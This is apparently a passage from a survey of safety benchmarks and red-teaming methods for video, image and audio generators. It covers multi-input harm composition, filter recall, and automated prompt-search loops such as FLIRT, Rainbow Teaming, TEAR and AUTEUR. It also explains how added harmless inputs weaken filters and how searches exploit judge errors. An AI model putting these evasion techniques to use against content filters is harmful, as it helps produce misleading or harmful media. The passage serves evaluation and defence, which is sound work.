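| Generator | Unsafety, all categories | Misinformation | Copyright and trademark | Quality, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-3 Turbo | 17.1 | 1.0 | 28.8 | 46.9 |
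| Kling 1.0 | 24.7 | 23.2 | 31.2 | 59.8 |
| I2VGen-XL | 31.0 | 9.2 | 33.7 | 50.1 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | 33.6 | 20.6 | 29.0 | 63.2 |
| CogVideoX | 44.5 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 66.8 |

These are average scores, not the share of outputs that were unsafe. An average of 44.5 could mean that just under half of the videos were completely harmful or that all of them were somewhat harmful, so the figures aren't comparable with those from T2VSafetyBench.

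The copyright scores are almost the same for all five generators, even though only Gen-3 Turbo and Kling have input filters. Those filters apparently did little to block logos. The misinformation scores vary far more. Gen-3 Turbo scored 1.0, but its quality score in that category was only 27.7, so it may have either blocked the requests or failed to follow them.

SafeGen-Bench is meant to test harmless inputs that become harmful together, but some of its text prompts are harmful on their own. A text filter caught 35 percent of the prompts about self-harm and none of those about misinformation. The category scores combine pairs whose text is already harmful with pairs whose inputs are harmful only together, so they can't show how much of the harm comes from the combination.

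### Harmful and harmless versions of one scenario

One way to avoid this confusion is to decide in advance which input will be harmful. Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptGuard*, did this for a dataset called ConceptRisk, which they built to train and test an input filter. It covers 200 harmful concepts, with 40 scenarios for each. (The first author is a different Ma from the one behind SafeGen-Bench.)

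For trademark counterfeiting, one of the milder concepts, the language model Grok-3 writes an image prompt for the still scene, perhaps a workbench covered in imitation badges, and a text prompt for the movement, perhaps a trader sewing one onto a bag. It then rewrites both prompts to remove the harm, and an image generator draws both versions of the scene. The researchers combine the two pictures and two text prompts in three ways: both inputs harmful, only the text harmful, or only the picture harmful.

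Comparing the three combinations shows in which input a filter misses harm. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general-purpose model that can read images, judged 95 percent of cases correctly when only the text was harmful but 84 percent when only the picture was. A smaller model, LLaVA-OneVision, dropped from 96 to 64 percent. Testing only with harmful text would have overstated the reliability of both models.

The fourth combination, a harmless picture with harmless text, serves only as a safe example in training. ConceptRisk therefore can't test harm that arises from combining two harmless inputs. The rewriting removes the harm from each input, so nothing harmful remains when they are combined.

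The rewriting instruction also specifies an uplifting tone and a harmless or beneficial activity in place of the harmful one, so the trader might become a volunteer who sews quilts for a hospital. A filter could then learn to detect cheerful writing rather than the absence of counterfeiting. Changing only the badge, much as CoPro changes only the harmful concept, would avoid this problem.

Ma, Cai and colleagues also applied the method to 695 prompts from T2VSafetyBench, which gave 2,085 tests. It doesn't work well for the 162 prompts about temporal risk, because the instruction to Grok-3 calls for a clearly harmful first frame, while a temporal prompt is supposed to have no harmful frames. Either the new picture shows the harm and the test no longer concerns temporal risk, or it doesn't and the picture's "unsafe" label is wrong. The problem affects the two combinations that use the harmful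 picture, which make up 324 tests.

### All the combinations of four inputs

Jiang and colleagues' Multi2AV-Safety covers every way of choosing at least two inputs from text, images, audio and video:

$$\binom{4}{2}+\binom{4}{3}+\binom{4}{4}=6+4+1=11$$

The researchers started with written scenarios, mostly from older prompt sets, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to revise and extend them. GPT-5 then wrote a harmless counterpart for each one that kept the same people, objects and setting. Other models turned the harmful and harmless texts into pictures, speech and videos. Each request combines inputs from a single scenario. A model screened the requests, and three people then reviewed the machine-made material twice, checking each input alone and the request as a whole.

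Every request has a count, $k$, of the inputs that are harmful on their own. If a request has $n$ inputs, $k$ can be anything from 0 to $n$. The table shows how this would work for a fake report about a flood in a real town. (Misinformation isn't one of the benchmark's five categories, so this is only an illustration.)

| $k$ | Text | Picture | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Make a live news report from this place" | The town hall on a dry day, with the town's name on a sign | A voice says that the water has reached the first floor |
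| 1 | "Make a live news report from this place" | The town hall on a dry day, with the town's name on a sign | A voice says that the named town is under water |
| 3 | A request for a fake report of a flood in the named town | A fabricated photograph of the town hall under water | A voice says that the named town is under water |

In the first row, the recording could be about any flood, or come from a radio play. The false claim appears only when the generator combines the voice and the town hall in one report. None of the inputs contains anything that a filter should block if it checks each one separately.

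Jiang and colleagues call the harm composed if none of the inputs is harmful on its own ($k=0$), diluted if some are, and full if all are. The benchmark has 1,450 requests with composed harm, 7,224 with diluted harm and 2,350 with full harm.

Diluted harm is the easiest to produce, since the team only has to replace some of the harmful inputs with their harmless counterparts. Composed harm needs new material, because replacing all the inputs would make the request harmless, as in ConceptRisk. Half of the composed requests spread an event over several inputs in a fixed order, and the benchmark labels these "temporal". T2VSafetyBench uses the word differently, for cases where the prompt can be openly offensive as long as each frame of the video is harmless.

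The other half of the composed requests come from a group of requests that disguise their purpose to get past filters. None of the composed requests come from the largest group, in which the harmful purpose is explicit. Comparing composed harm with the rest of the benchmark therefore mixes differences in how the harm is divided with differences in how openly it is expressed. The comparison also leaves out requests that are neither explicit nor disguised. For example, an ordinary request to make the people in two photographs hug can still produce a misleading video of two politicians.

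### What the generators produced

The researchers relied on labels from three human experts because three automatic judges had often disagreed. A clip counted as harmful only if it showed the intended scenario. Most clips last only five seconds, but the experts must have spent about 140 hours in total watching them.

| Generator | Requests tested | Unsafe-output rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 11,024 | 34.02% |
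| MiniMax-H3 | 9,324 | 73.20% |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 5,024 | 78.76% |
| LTX-2 | 11,024 | 91.65% |

Seedance 2.0, a commercial service from ByteDance, was the only one of the four with a provider's filter. It refused 3,804 requests, and these refusals count as safe. Of the 7,220 clips it made, 52 percent were harmful. The refusals explain much but not all of its lead over the open models. The rates for MiniMax-H3 and daVinci-MagiHuman are less comparable because they cover only ten and four of the combinations, respectively.

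LTX-2 also made some of the input videos, as did daVinci-MagiHuman. This could favour scenarios that LTX-2 can generate and does not refuse. But the effect is probably small, because LTX-2's rate was also between 87 and 99 percent for pairs that didn't include a video.

For Seedance, whether a request included text from the scenario mattered more than the number of inputs. It produced harmful clips for 45 percent of requests with that text and 17 percent of those without it. For LTX-2, the rate was lower with text (89 percent) than without it (97 percent). One possible reason is that a generator can produce a harmful clip from a harmful picture or video just by continuing it, without interpreting the request. Composed harm is a better test of what the generator adds, since none of the inputs is harmful on its own.

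The table gives the unsafe-output rates for composed harm only.

| Number of inputs | Requests | Seedance 2.0 | LTX-2 | MiniMax-H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200 | 24.3% | 85.7% | 61.9% |
| 3 | 200 | 44.5% | 77.5% | 66.0% |
| 4 | 50 | 74.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |

Whether more inputs are more dangerous depends on the model. Adding inputs made Seedance much less safe but made LTX-2 safer. Perhaps LTX-2 has trouble combining four inputs into one scene, while Seedance can combine them but its filter misses the result.

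### What the input filters missed

Jiang and colleagues also tested eight existing input filters and their own, PerceptGuard, measuring recall, the share of harmful requests that a filter flags. Only two of the eight could process all four kinds of input. Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model, flagged 61.35 percent of the harmful requests, and GuardReasoner-Omni, a dedicated filter, flagged 71.50 percent.

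The other six filters flagged between 9.72 and 59.58 percent, but these figures include inputs that the filters couldn't read. Qwen3Guard, for example, reads only text and skipped the 4,325 requests without text. Its recall was 36 percent for the whole benchmark and 58 percent for the requests that contained text. The lower figure is the relevant one for a company that plans to rely on this filter alone, while the higher one better measures how well the filter detects harm in requests it can read.

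PerceptGuard flagged 86.06 percent, but it had an advantage because it was trained on the same classification of requests that the benchmark uses. Its lead was largest on disguised and temporal requests, and it did no better than GuardReasoner-Omni on explicit ones.

A filter could reach 100 percent recall by blocking everything, so the researchers also made 550 harmless requests by removing the harmful inputs from existing requests. PerceptGuard wrongly flagged 9 percent of these, Qwen3-Omni 10 percent and GuardReasoner-Omni 24 percent. On a harder set of 428 harmless pairs in which the picture or the text looks suspicious by itself, PerceptGuard wrongly flagged 43 percent and the other two about 65 percent each. The filters therefore both miss harmful combinations and flag harmless ones.

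The most convincing result comes from a smaller experiment with 100 harmful inputs. The researchers paired each one with a single harmless input, then added a second and a third. Qwen3-Omni's recall fell from 79 to 70 and then 60 percent, and GuardReasoner-Omni's from 73 to 59 and then 56 percent. Because nothing else changed, differences between scenarios can't explain the drop. PerceptGuard's recall rose from 76 to 89 percent, then fell to 79 percent.

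The extra inputs did not make the generators consistently safer. Seedance produced harmful clips for 30, 28 and 36 percent of these requests, and MiniMax-H3 for 79, 73 and 83 percent. A user who adds irrelevant material may therefore weaken a filter and still get a harmful video.

### Why the groups become so small

A benchmark of 11,024 requests sounds large, but each new input multiplies the number of cases. An explicit request with $n$ inputs can have its harm in any of $2^n-1$ places, since each input is either harmful or harmless and at least one must be harmful. For all 11 combinations, that gives

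$$6(2^2-1)+4(2^3-1)+(2^4-1)=18+28+15=61$$

different patterns. The published counts work out at 300 requests for each pattern with two inputs, but only 25 for each pattern with three or four. Dividing the 25 among five harm categories leaves about five requests per category, so a single clip can change the rate by 20 percentage points.

Even without that division, a rate of 50 percent from 25 requests has a margin of error of about 20 points. With 300 requests, the margin is about 6 points. Raising every pattern to 300 would take 18,300 explicit requests instead of the current 6,475, and three people would have to judge each resulting clip from every generator.

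The change from two inputs to four in the composed-harm table is too large to be chance, even with a group of only 50. Seedance's measured rate for four inputs is 74 percent, and the true rate is probably between 60 and 84 percent, far above its 24 percent for two inputs. The real uncertainty is greater, because that range was calculated as if the requests were independent, and many of them are versions of the same scenarios.

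For most purposes, it would be better to test fewer patterns with more scenarios in each. The experiment with 100 harmful inputs needed only 300 requests and showed the effect of harmless additions more clearly than the full benchmark could.

### Do people use these combinations?

Little public evidence shows how often people combine inputs. Ma and colleagues say people commonly prompt a generator with a picture and text, which is plausible, but they give no usage figures. VidProM is a collection of text prompts that people gave to video generators, so it can't show how often they added a recording or another video.

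The mix of the 11 input combinations in Multi2AV-Safety reflects the benchmark's design rather than how often people use each one. About 39 percent of its requests have no text from the scenario, only a fixed instruction to make a video from the supplied material. That seems high, since people usually tell a generator what they want. The benchmark also has nearly as many requests with a picture and a recording (1,500) as with a picture and text (1,849).

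The overall rate for Seedance depends heavily on this mix, because its rates for individual combinations range from 5.5 percent (an image, a recording and a video) to 65.9 percent (text, a recording and a video). The rate for an image with text is 37.4 percent, which is fairly close to the published average only by coincidence. The comparison with LTX-2 is more reliable, because LTX-2 had the higher rate in all 11 combinations.

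A rare combination is still worth testing because someone who wants a harmful video can choose whichever inputs work best. For this kind of misuse, the worst combination matters more than the average. Seedance's highest rate, 65.9 percent, comes from 375 requests and has a margin of error of about 5 points. Its next highest rate is 52.6 percent. Its developers would learn more from the gap between these two rates than from the overall figure of 34 percent.

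## What changes when prompts are revised after seeing the output?

Someone who wants a harmful clip can try again after a failure. Adaptive red teaming accounts for these retries, which a fixed list of prompts doesn't. A language model proposes a prompt, the tested model makes a clip, and a judge scores it. The language model then uses the score to propose the next prompt.

Suppose the first prompt for fake flood footage produces a convincing street but a garbled news banner. The judge might flag the town's name as illegible, and the prompt-writing model could then specify a shorter banner in larger letters. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes such a loop for image generators. Its judge returns a safety label, a harm score, reasons and guidance for the next attempt.

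### From the verdict to the next prompt

*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used safety judgments of the output to revise the examples in a few-shot instruction. The first examples were a few handwritten prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion. A small language model, GPT-Neo, wrote a new prompt, and two classifiers judged whether the resulting image was unsafe. If it was, the new prompt could replace one of the examples. The most effective rule replaced the lowest-scoring example whenever the new prompt had a higher harm score.

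Over 1,000 rounds, 85.2 percent of the prompts written under this rule produced unsafe images. An adapted version of Perez and colleagues' few-shot method, which uses the scores only once, to pick its examples, reached 33.6 percent. However, only 57 percent of the loop's prompts were unique, compared with 98 percent for the few-shot method.

Reinforcement learning changes the prompt-writing model itself. The model writes several prompts for the same target, and each receives a reward based on the output it produces. If four prompts receive 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the first scores 0.4 above the average of the other three, so training makes prompts like it more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from changing too much. Perez and colleagues trained their question-writing model this way.

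Both approaches can get stuck on one kind of prompt, since selecting prompts by a single harm score may keep favoring the same effective family (*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, 2026). To avoid this, *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) keeps an archive, a grid that stores the best prompt found for each combination of features. For video, the rows could be harm categories and the columns kinds of footage, such as studio broadcasts or phone recordings. A prompt for a fake studio report about a flood would then compete only with prompts for other false studio broadcasts.

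In each round, a language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit another cell of the grid. A judge compares the new output with the output from that cell's current prompt, and the prompt with the more harmful output stays. A successful prompt for a fake flood report can thus be rewritten into one for a fake report about a bank closure. Samvelyan and colleagues tested chat models with a grid of 100 cells. After 2,000 rounds, about 92 percent of the stored prompts succeeded against two Llama models, and 98 percent against Mistral and Vicuna.

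Later work extends the idea. *RainbowPlus* (2025) stores several prompts in each cell, and *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) mentions an archive search against an image generator.

### TEAR: a search for harmful video

*TEAR*, from November 2025, combines training with revision. It first trains a Llama 3 model on example prompts, then uses reinforcement learning. The reward depends partly on the text of the prompt and partly on whether the video matches the meaning of the original seed prompt and stays consistent from frame to frame. A second model, which can process video, then revises each prompt using the judge's comments.

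The evaluation started from 390 seed prompts, 65 in each of six harm categories, and covered five generators. GPT-4o judged the videos. The table shows the share of cases that produced a harmful video on the two open generators.

| Prompts | Hunyuan-Video | Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| TEAR | 82.3% | 80.5% |
| FLIRT, adapted to video | 57.2% | 56.4% |
| T2VSafetyBench | 40.8% | 37.2% |
| Ordinary video prompts | 2.6% | 2.3% |

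Hunyuan-Video looks twice as unsafe under TEAR's search as under T2VSafetyBench. Both figures can be right, because T2VSafetyBench measures how often a given set of prompts produces harmful videos, while TEAR measures how often its search can find a prompt that does.

Much of TEAR's success came before any revision. Its first prompts succeeded 57 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the generator, and eight rounds of revision raised this to between 83 and 95 percent. TEAR's two rates in the table are just below 83 percent, so they may come from fewer rounds or a separate run.

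### AUTEUR: a search for harmful sound

*AUTEUR*, from November 2026, applies a similar combination to sound-effect models. A version of Mistral-7B learns to write sound descriptions, first from reviewed examples and then by reinforcement learning. The reward for a clip is

$$R = 0.8H + 0.1F_{\text{scene}} + 0.1F_{\text{voice}}$$

where $H$ is the judged harm, and the two $F$ terms measure how well the clip matches the sounds and the voice in the original caption. All three run from 0 to 1. Two models that can process audio supply the harm score, with Qwen3-Omni counting for 70 percent and Audio Flamingo 3 for 30 percent. A prompt that produces no clip earns zero.

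The fidelity terms discourage the model from writing prompts for the same alarming noise whatever the caption says, but their influence is small. Raising both fidelity scores from 0 to 1 adds only as much reward as raising the harm score by 0.25. Suppose a caption asks for mocking laughter in a school corridor. A piercing shriek with no laughter might score 0.9 for harm, 0.2 for the scene and 0.1 for the voice, for a reward of 0.75. A clip with the right laughter might score 0.6 for harm and 0.9 for both kinds of fidelity, for a reward of only 0.66.

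The final score is stricter and requires two judges to rate the clip's harm at 0.5 or more. The first, Audio Flamingo 3, also guides the revisions, and it must assign the clip to the intended harm category. The second, Qwen2-Audio, has no role in the training or the search.

The researchers used four of TTA-Bench's five categories and allowed up to 20 revisions per case. The percentages are consistent with 40 cases per category, or 160 for each generator.

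| Generator | AUTEUR | FLIRT | Cases that passed the text filter | AUTEUR's rate among those | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM | 71.9% | 60.6% | 86.2% | 83% | 8.74 |
| ElevenLabs | 73.8% | Not run | 90% | 82% | 5.16 |
| TangoFlux | 79.4% | 68.8% | 86.2% | 92% | 7.56 |
| Kling | 95.6% | Not run | 99.4% | 96% | 2.39 |

Filters account for most of the 16-point gap that makes Kling's sound service appear much less safe than the open model TangoFlux. The researchers put Meta's Llama Guard in front of the two open models, while the commercial services used their own filters. Among the cases that passed the filters, the gap shrinks to 4 points.

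On TangoFlux, AUTEUR succeeded in about 17 more of the 160 cases than FLIRT. Its reinforcement learning seems to account for this advantage, since without that stage its combined success rate on the two open models was 63.1 percent, slightly below FLIRT's 64.7 percent. Kling had no baseline, so it is impossible to tell whether the 95.6 percent success rate there reflects a powerful search or a generator on which almost any method could have succeeded.

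### Prompts fitted to one model

A search keeps the prompts that work on the model being tested. If a team then publishes those prompts as a benchmark, that model will usually look less safe than the others. Samvelyan and colleagues measured this effect by running each archive of prompts on other chat models. In the table, each row is the model the prompts were found on, and each column is the model they were tested on.

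| Prompts found on | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

Llama 2 looks the least safe of the five models when tested with prompts found on Llama 2 itself, but the safest when tested with prompts found on Mistral. On average, the prompts kept about half of their success rate when used on another model.

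The usual way to compare models is a transfer test, which tries only prompts found on other models. On average, these prompts succeed 13 percent of the time on Llama 2, 28 percent on Llama 3, 69 percent on Vicuna and 80 percent on Mistral. Searching separately against each model hides these differences, because it succeeds 90 to 96 percent of the time on all four.

Transfer tests have the opposite weakness, because prompts found on a poorly protected model may be too weak to get past a well-protected one, as those found on Mistral were against Llama 2. Mehrabi and colleagues saw a milder version of this with image models. Prompts that had worked on standard Stable Diffusion worked 55 percent of the time on its most protected version, while those from the protected version worked 87 percent of the time on the standard one. A low transfer rate therefore doesn't show that a model would withstand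 prompts found by searching against it directly.

In AUTEUR's tests, Kling's rate was 95.6 percent with prompts fitted to Kling and about 79 percent with prompts fitted to either open model. Even the lower rate is above AudioLDM's 71.9 percent with prompts fitted to AudioLDM, so the fitting doesn't fully explain Kling's poor result.

TEAR's prompts transferred more evenly, with success rates between 68.5 and 82.6 percent across the 20 pairs of generators and an average of 76.4 percent. The researchers see this as evidence that all the generators share a weakness. The evenness could also come from mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o, which scored every video and would probably misjudge the same kind of scene whichever generator made it.

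### The judge's mistakes

A search optimises prompts for the judge's verdict, so it can find the judge's errors as well as the generator's failures. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a version of their method that selected prompts by Llama Guard's harm score. It succeeded more often than the usual version, which compares pairs of answers, when Llama Guard judged the results, but less often when GPT-4 did. The search had probably selected prompts whose answers Llama Guard scores as more harmful than they are.

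TEAR is exposed to this problem because GPT-4o both guided the revisions and decided the final score. GPT-4o flagged only 2 to 3 percent of the videos from ordinary prompts, which suggests that it rarely flags ordinary videos by mistake. But repeated revision can still lead to unusual videos that GPT-4o gets wrong.

With more attempts, even a judge that rarely errs is more likely to flag a harmless clip. Suppose a prompt produces only harmless sounds, such as a shrieking kettle, and the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of the clips. Over the 21 attempts that AUTEUR allows, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{21}$, or 66 percent. If a second judge with the same error rate checks only the flagged clip, the chance of a false success drops to about 3 percent.

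That calculation assumes that the two judges make unrelated mistakes. AUTEUR's second judge, Qwen2-Audio, comes from the same developer as Qwen3-Omni, which supplied most of the harm score in training, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Human listeners confirmed 86 percent of the automatic successes from the open models but didn't review the Kling clips.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested their loop with unreliable classifiers by randomly flipping up to 20 percent of the labels. The best rule still reached 77.6 percent. But a search can't learn to exploit random errors the way it could a consistent one, such as always labeling ketchup as blood.

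*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that the success rates of several methods for attacking chat models drop significantly after a correction for false alarms. It recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. AUTEUR's search stops as soon as one clip satisfies its first judge.

### How many attempts?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they accurately estimate comparable quantities. In one of their examples, Huang and colleagues compared two attack methods on the chat model Llama 2 and reported success rates of 89 and 31 percent. The first method could select the most harmful-looking of 392 answers to each request, while the second had only one answer.

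If a prompt produces harm with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

A video prompt that works 10 percent of the time has a 61 percent chance of working at least once in nine attempts, and an 89 percent chance in 21, if it is repeated unchanged. A fair test of revision therefore has to compare it with repeating the original prompt the same number of times.

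Chouldechova and colleagues ran such a test on a chat model. They gave a small version of Llama 2 each of 160 requests up to 50 times, at a high randomness setting. For 83 percent of the requests, their judge classified at least one answer as harmful. The published rate for a single attempt was 31 percent. Most of the 17 specialised attack methods in the original comparison had scored below 60 percent on the same model, though with a slightly different judge.

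Neither TEAR nor AUTEUR includes simple repetition among its main baselines, so some of the improvement over successive rounds may come from having more attempts. Their baselines also lacked the training that each method received. AUTEUR does report its success rate after each revision, which is more useful than a single percentage. The rate reached its final value by the second revision for Kling, the eighth for TangoFlux and the twelfth for AudioLDM.

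Even with equal budgets, a judge's errors can make two equally unsafe systems appear different. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time, and a judge that correctly labels about 80 percent of each system's outputs. If the judge mostly misses harm from one system and mostly raises false alarms about the other, the measured failure rates can be 46 and 60 percent, respectively. They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

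### A fixed set or a renewed one?

A fixed public set avoids the problem of unequal searches, but its prompts can leak into filter lists and training data, sometimes by accident.

Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse 1,200 prompts from 12 of their archives, then tested it with 300 prompts from three other archives. The test prompts' success rate fell from 92 to 0.3 percent, but a new search against the retrained model still succeeded 39 percent of the time. The model had improved, though much less than the existing prompts suggested. Because the test prompts were not used in training, the result also shows that a benchmark can lose its value even if developers never see its exact wording.

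A renewed set stays ahead of such training and can keep up with generators' new capabilities. But if the unsafe-output rate falls from 40 to 30 percent in a year, the generators may be safer or the new prompts may be weaker. Running the new prompts on last year's generators would help show which, if those generators are still available. Sora 2, an important model, can no longer be tested this way because OpenAI has withdrawn it.

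To compare generators, a team could search for prompts on a few models outside the comparison and then freeze the prompt set. It would run those prompts on every tested generator, with the same number of attempts and a judge not used in the search. A developer looking for one generator's worst failures should run a new search against it. At the $1.05 per clip assumed earlier for Google's video model, nine attempts at each of 390 seeds would cost up to about $3,700, excluding any training.

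### Who gets the prompts?

People who want harmful clips can also use effective attack prompts, sometimes on more than one service. Miao and colleagues therefore release the attack prompts in T2VSafetyBench only on request and for research. Jiang and colleagues plan to restrict all of Multi2AV-Safety, along with their filter's training data and the harmful clips from their tests. Users will have to agree to use the material only for legitimate safety research and not to pass on the most dangerous parts. *AUTEUR* recommends controlled access to prompts and recordings.

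These restrictions make casual misuse harder, but also make it harder for outsiders to check the labels or reproduce a score. They offer less protection against leakage, because a company's own safety team can reasonably call its work safety research and may use the prompts to improve the filter that the benchmark is supposed to test. Many of the seeds are also already public. Jiang and colleagues took some of the seeds for their explicit requests from I2P, SafeSora and T2VSafetyBench.

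An independent tester could keep a second set of prompts private and run it alongside the public one. If a new generator does much better on the public prompts, leakage is a likely explanation. The tester would first have to confirm that the two sets are equally hard, for instance by running both on a generator released before the public set.

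## Does each prompt test what its label says?

A prompt set can be private, new and identical for every generator and still give a misleading score. In the flood example, 27 percent of the requested clips were harmful. The score could be this low because the filter worked well, because the generator couldn't draw a legible banner, or because some prompts described scenes that weren't misinformation, and these causes can't be distinguished from the score alone.

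### Three chances behind one rate

A harmful clip appears only if the model accepts the prompt ($A$), the clip shows the scene described ($R$), and that scene is harmful ($H$). Leaving aside harm that appears by accident, the unsafe-output rate is

$$U = P(A)\times P(R\mid A)\times P(H\mid A,R)$$

In the flood example, the filter let through 90 percent of the requests, and 30 percent of the resulting clips were harmful. If every properly rendered scene was harmful, the generator properly rendered 30 percent of the requests it accepted, and $U = 0.9 \times 0.3 = 27$ percent. A second generator that accepts only 40 percent of the prompts but properly renders 90 percent of those would have a rate of 36 percent. The first generator looks safer, even though it blocks only one request in ten and the second blocks six in ten. If the first generator improves until it also renders 90 percent properly,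 and its filter stays the same, its rate triples to 81 percent.

The third factor depends on the prompts. If 10 of 50 prompts describe floods that really happened, a perfect generator with no filter would score only 80 percent. An output filter adds a fourth factor, the chance that a harmful clip gets past it.

Potter and colleagues published enough figures to separate acceptance from the rest. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming both are shares of all prompts.

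| Generator and type of prompt | Accepted | Harmful, share of all prompts | Harmful, share of accepted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Reel, direct | 19% | 8% | 42% |
| Nova Reel, less openly harmful | 54% | 11% | 20% |
| Luma, direct | 58% | 19% | 33% |
| Luma, less openly harmful | 92% | 14% | 15% |

Nova Reel's filter accepted nearly three times as many of the less open prompts as of the more open ones. Once accepted, the less open prompts were only half as likely to produce harmful video, but they still produced it slightly more often overall. Luma's filter also accepted more of the less open prompts, but they succeeded less often once accepted and produced harmful video less often overall.

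Benchmarks differ in how they score refusals. *UniSAFE* counts them as safe, and most of GPT-5's harmless results in its tests were refusals. *AssurAI* (2025), a Korean set of risk prompts, reports that Google's Veo 2 blocked 15.8 percent of the video prompts, but it leaves the blocked prompts out of the average safety score, which therefore covers only the clips that Veo 2 made.

Rendering is harder to measure because a failed harmful clip can look like a deliberately softened one. One solution is to test the generator on harmless prompts of similar difficulty. When Potter and colleagues asked for harmless videos containing written text, OpenSora 1.2 scored 0.4 percent for accuracy and Luma scored 59.7 percent. OpenSora 1.2 would therefore pass almost any safety test that depends on a legible news banner, because it can rarely render the text.

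But the harmless prompts have to closely resemble the harmful ones. Vchitect-2.0 was more accurate than OpenSora 1.2 across all the harmless tests (49 percent versus 37 percent), yet both produced harmful video for 46 percent of the direct prompts. For the fake flood report, a suitable harmless prompt would be the same reporter in waders under a banner announcing a village fair.

The harmless parts of the output can also help explain why something is missing. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared methods for removing unwanted content from image generators and checked whether the images still showed the rest of each prompt. When the prompt was for Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake, one method removed the fireworks along with Iron Man. If a video generator omits a logo but gets everything else right, a safeguard probably removed the logo, but if the whole scene is muddled,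 the generator probably couldn't render it.

### Did better generators become less safe?

Miao and colleagues predicted in 2024 that unsafe output would increase as video generators improved. Their main evidence was that Pika scored far higher on temporal risk than three weaker generators did.

Two of those weaker generators, Stable Video Diffusion and Open-Sora 1.1, were also among the nine in the NeurIPS version. The table gives the GPT-4 judge's rates, with the human reviewers' rates in brackets.

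| Generator | Temporal risk, first version | Sequence of actions, NeurIPS | Transformation, NeurIPS | Meaning built up over time, NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pika (1.5 in the NeurIPS version) | 81.3% (90.6%) | 54.5% (40.0%) | 57.1% (77.1%) | 43.1% (18.1%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 2.7% (3.5%) | 38.2% (47.3%) | 42.9% (48.6%) | 40.3% (29.2%) |
| Open-Sora 1.1 | 3.7% (3.2%) | 58.2% (67.3%) | 74.3% (94.3%) | 55.6% (36.1%) |

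According to the GPT-4 judge, the rates for Stable Video Diffusion and Open-Sora rose more than tenfold, and Open-Sora's rate passed Pika's. The later version used a newer judge, but the human reviewers also found a large increase, so the change of judge can't fully explain it. The change in prompts is the most likely cause. The new sequences may be easier to animate, or some may contain a frame that is harmful by itself, in which case those sequences don't test temporal risk. Either way, the low rates in the first version depended on its prompts as well as the generators' limits.

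Later results for commercial video services don't show the predicted rise. *Between Safe Boundaries* (2026) reports that Veo 3.1, Sora 2, Seedance and Kling produced unsafe output for 2 to 10 percent of ordinary T2VSafetyBench prompts about public figures and 34 to 62 percent of those about violence. The rates for the four generators in the first version were 85 to 100 percent for public figures and 54 to 96 percent for violence.

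Safeguards probably account for much of the fall. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) states that the company didn't allow text prompts to generate public figures at launch. The studies also aren't fully comparable. Between the NeurIPS version and the 2026 results, Kling's rate for public figures fell from 44 to 8 percent, but its rate for violence rose from 36 to 62 percent.

The prediction holds better for generators without such filters. Zhang and colleagues ran their 6,432 prompts on eight open image generators. Those with higher published capability scores generally produced more harmful images, with a rank correlation of about 0.81. For logos, which often require legible lettering, the rate of harmful images rose from 74 percent for the oldest model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, to 97 percent for the most capable, HiDream.

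Explicit sexual content is an exception to this pattern. PixArt scored 21 percent in that category, far below the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that PixArt's developers trained it to avoid such images. These results fit a narrower version of the prediction, also given by Miao and colleagues, that better generators produce more unsafe output unless their developers act to prevent it.

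### Keeping only the prompts that work

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty about rendering by discarding prompts that rarely produce harm. This raises prompt effectiveness, which is how often a prompt labelled harmful yields harmful output from models that don't block it. Zhang and colleagues built T2I-RiskyPrompt in six steps:

1. They collected 12,251 prompts from older benchmarks, pictures of logos and cartoon characters, and lists of objects associated with crimes.
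2. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts to describe specific scenes and emphasize the harm category. It refused the pornographic ones, so the researchers trained a Llama 3 model on the other rewrites and used that instead.
3. A program removed prompts that were too similar to others.
4. GPT-4o assigned each prompt to one or more categories, and people checked its choices.
5. Two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX, made two images each from every prompt. People removed the prompts whose images didn't show the intended harm.
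6. People recorded what made the remaining images harmful.

Just over half of the prompts remained. Zhang and colleagues then compared them with older prompt sets by generating one image per prompt with each of eight models and counting how many images automatic classifiers flagged. The last two columns below are averages calculated from their results.

| Prompt set | All eight generators | SD3 and FLUX | The other six |
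|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 32.0% | 27.6% | 33.5% |
| T2ISafety | 51.2% | 46.8% | 52.7% |
| T2VSafetyBench | 52.5% | 49.0% | 53.7% |
| SafeSora | 55.1% | 50.9% | 56.5% |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt | 74.1% | 77.2% | 73.0% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two video benchmarks, T2VSafetyBench and SafeSora. A still image can't show a theft that takes several steps, so prompts whose harm depends on motion will look less effective than they would with a video generator. The comparison also covers only pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activities, and the classifiers miss many images of illegal trade.

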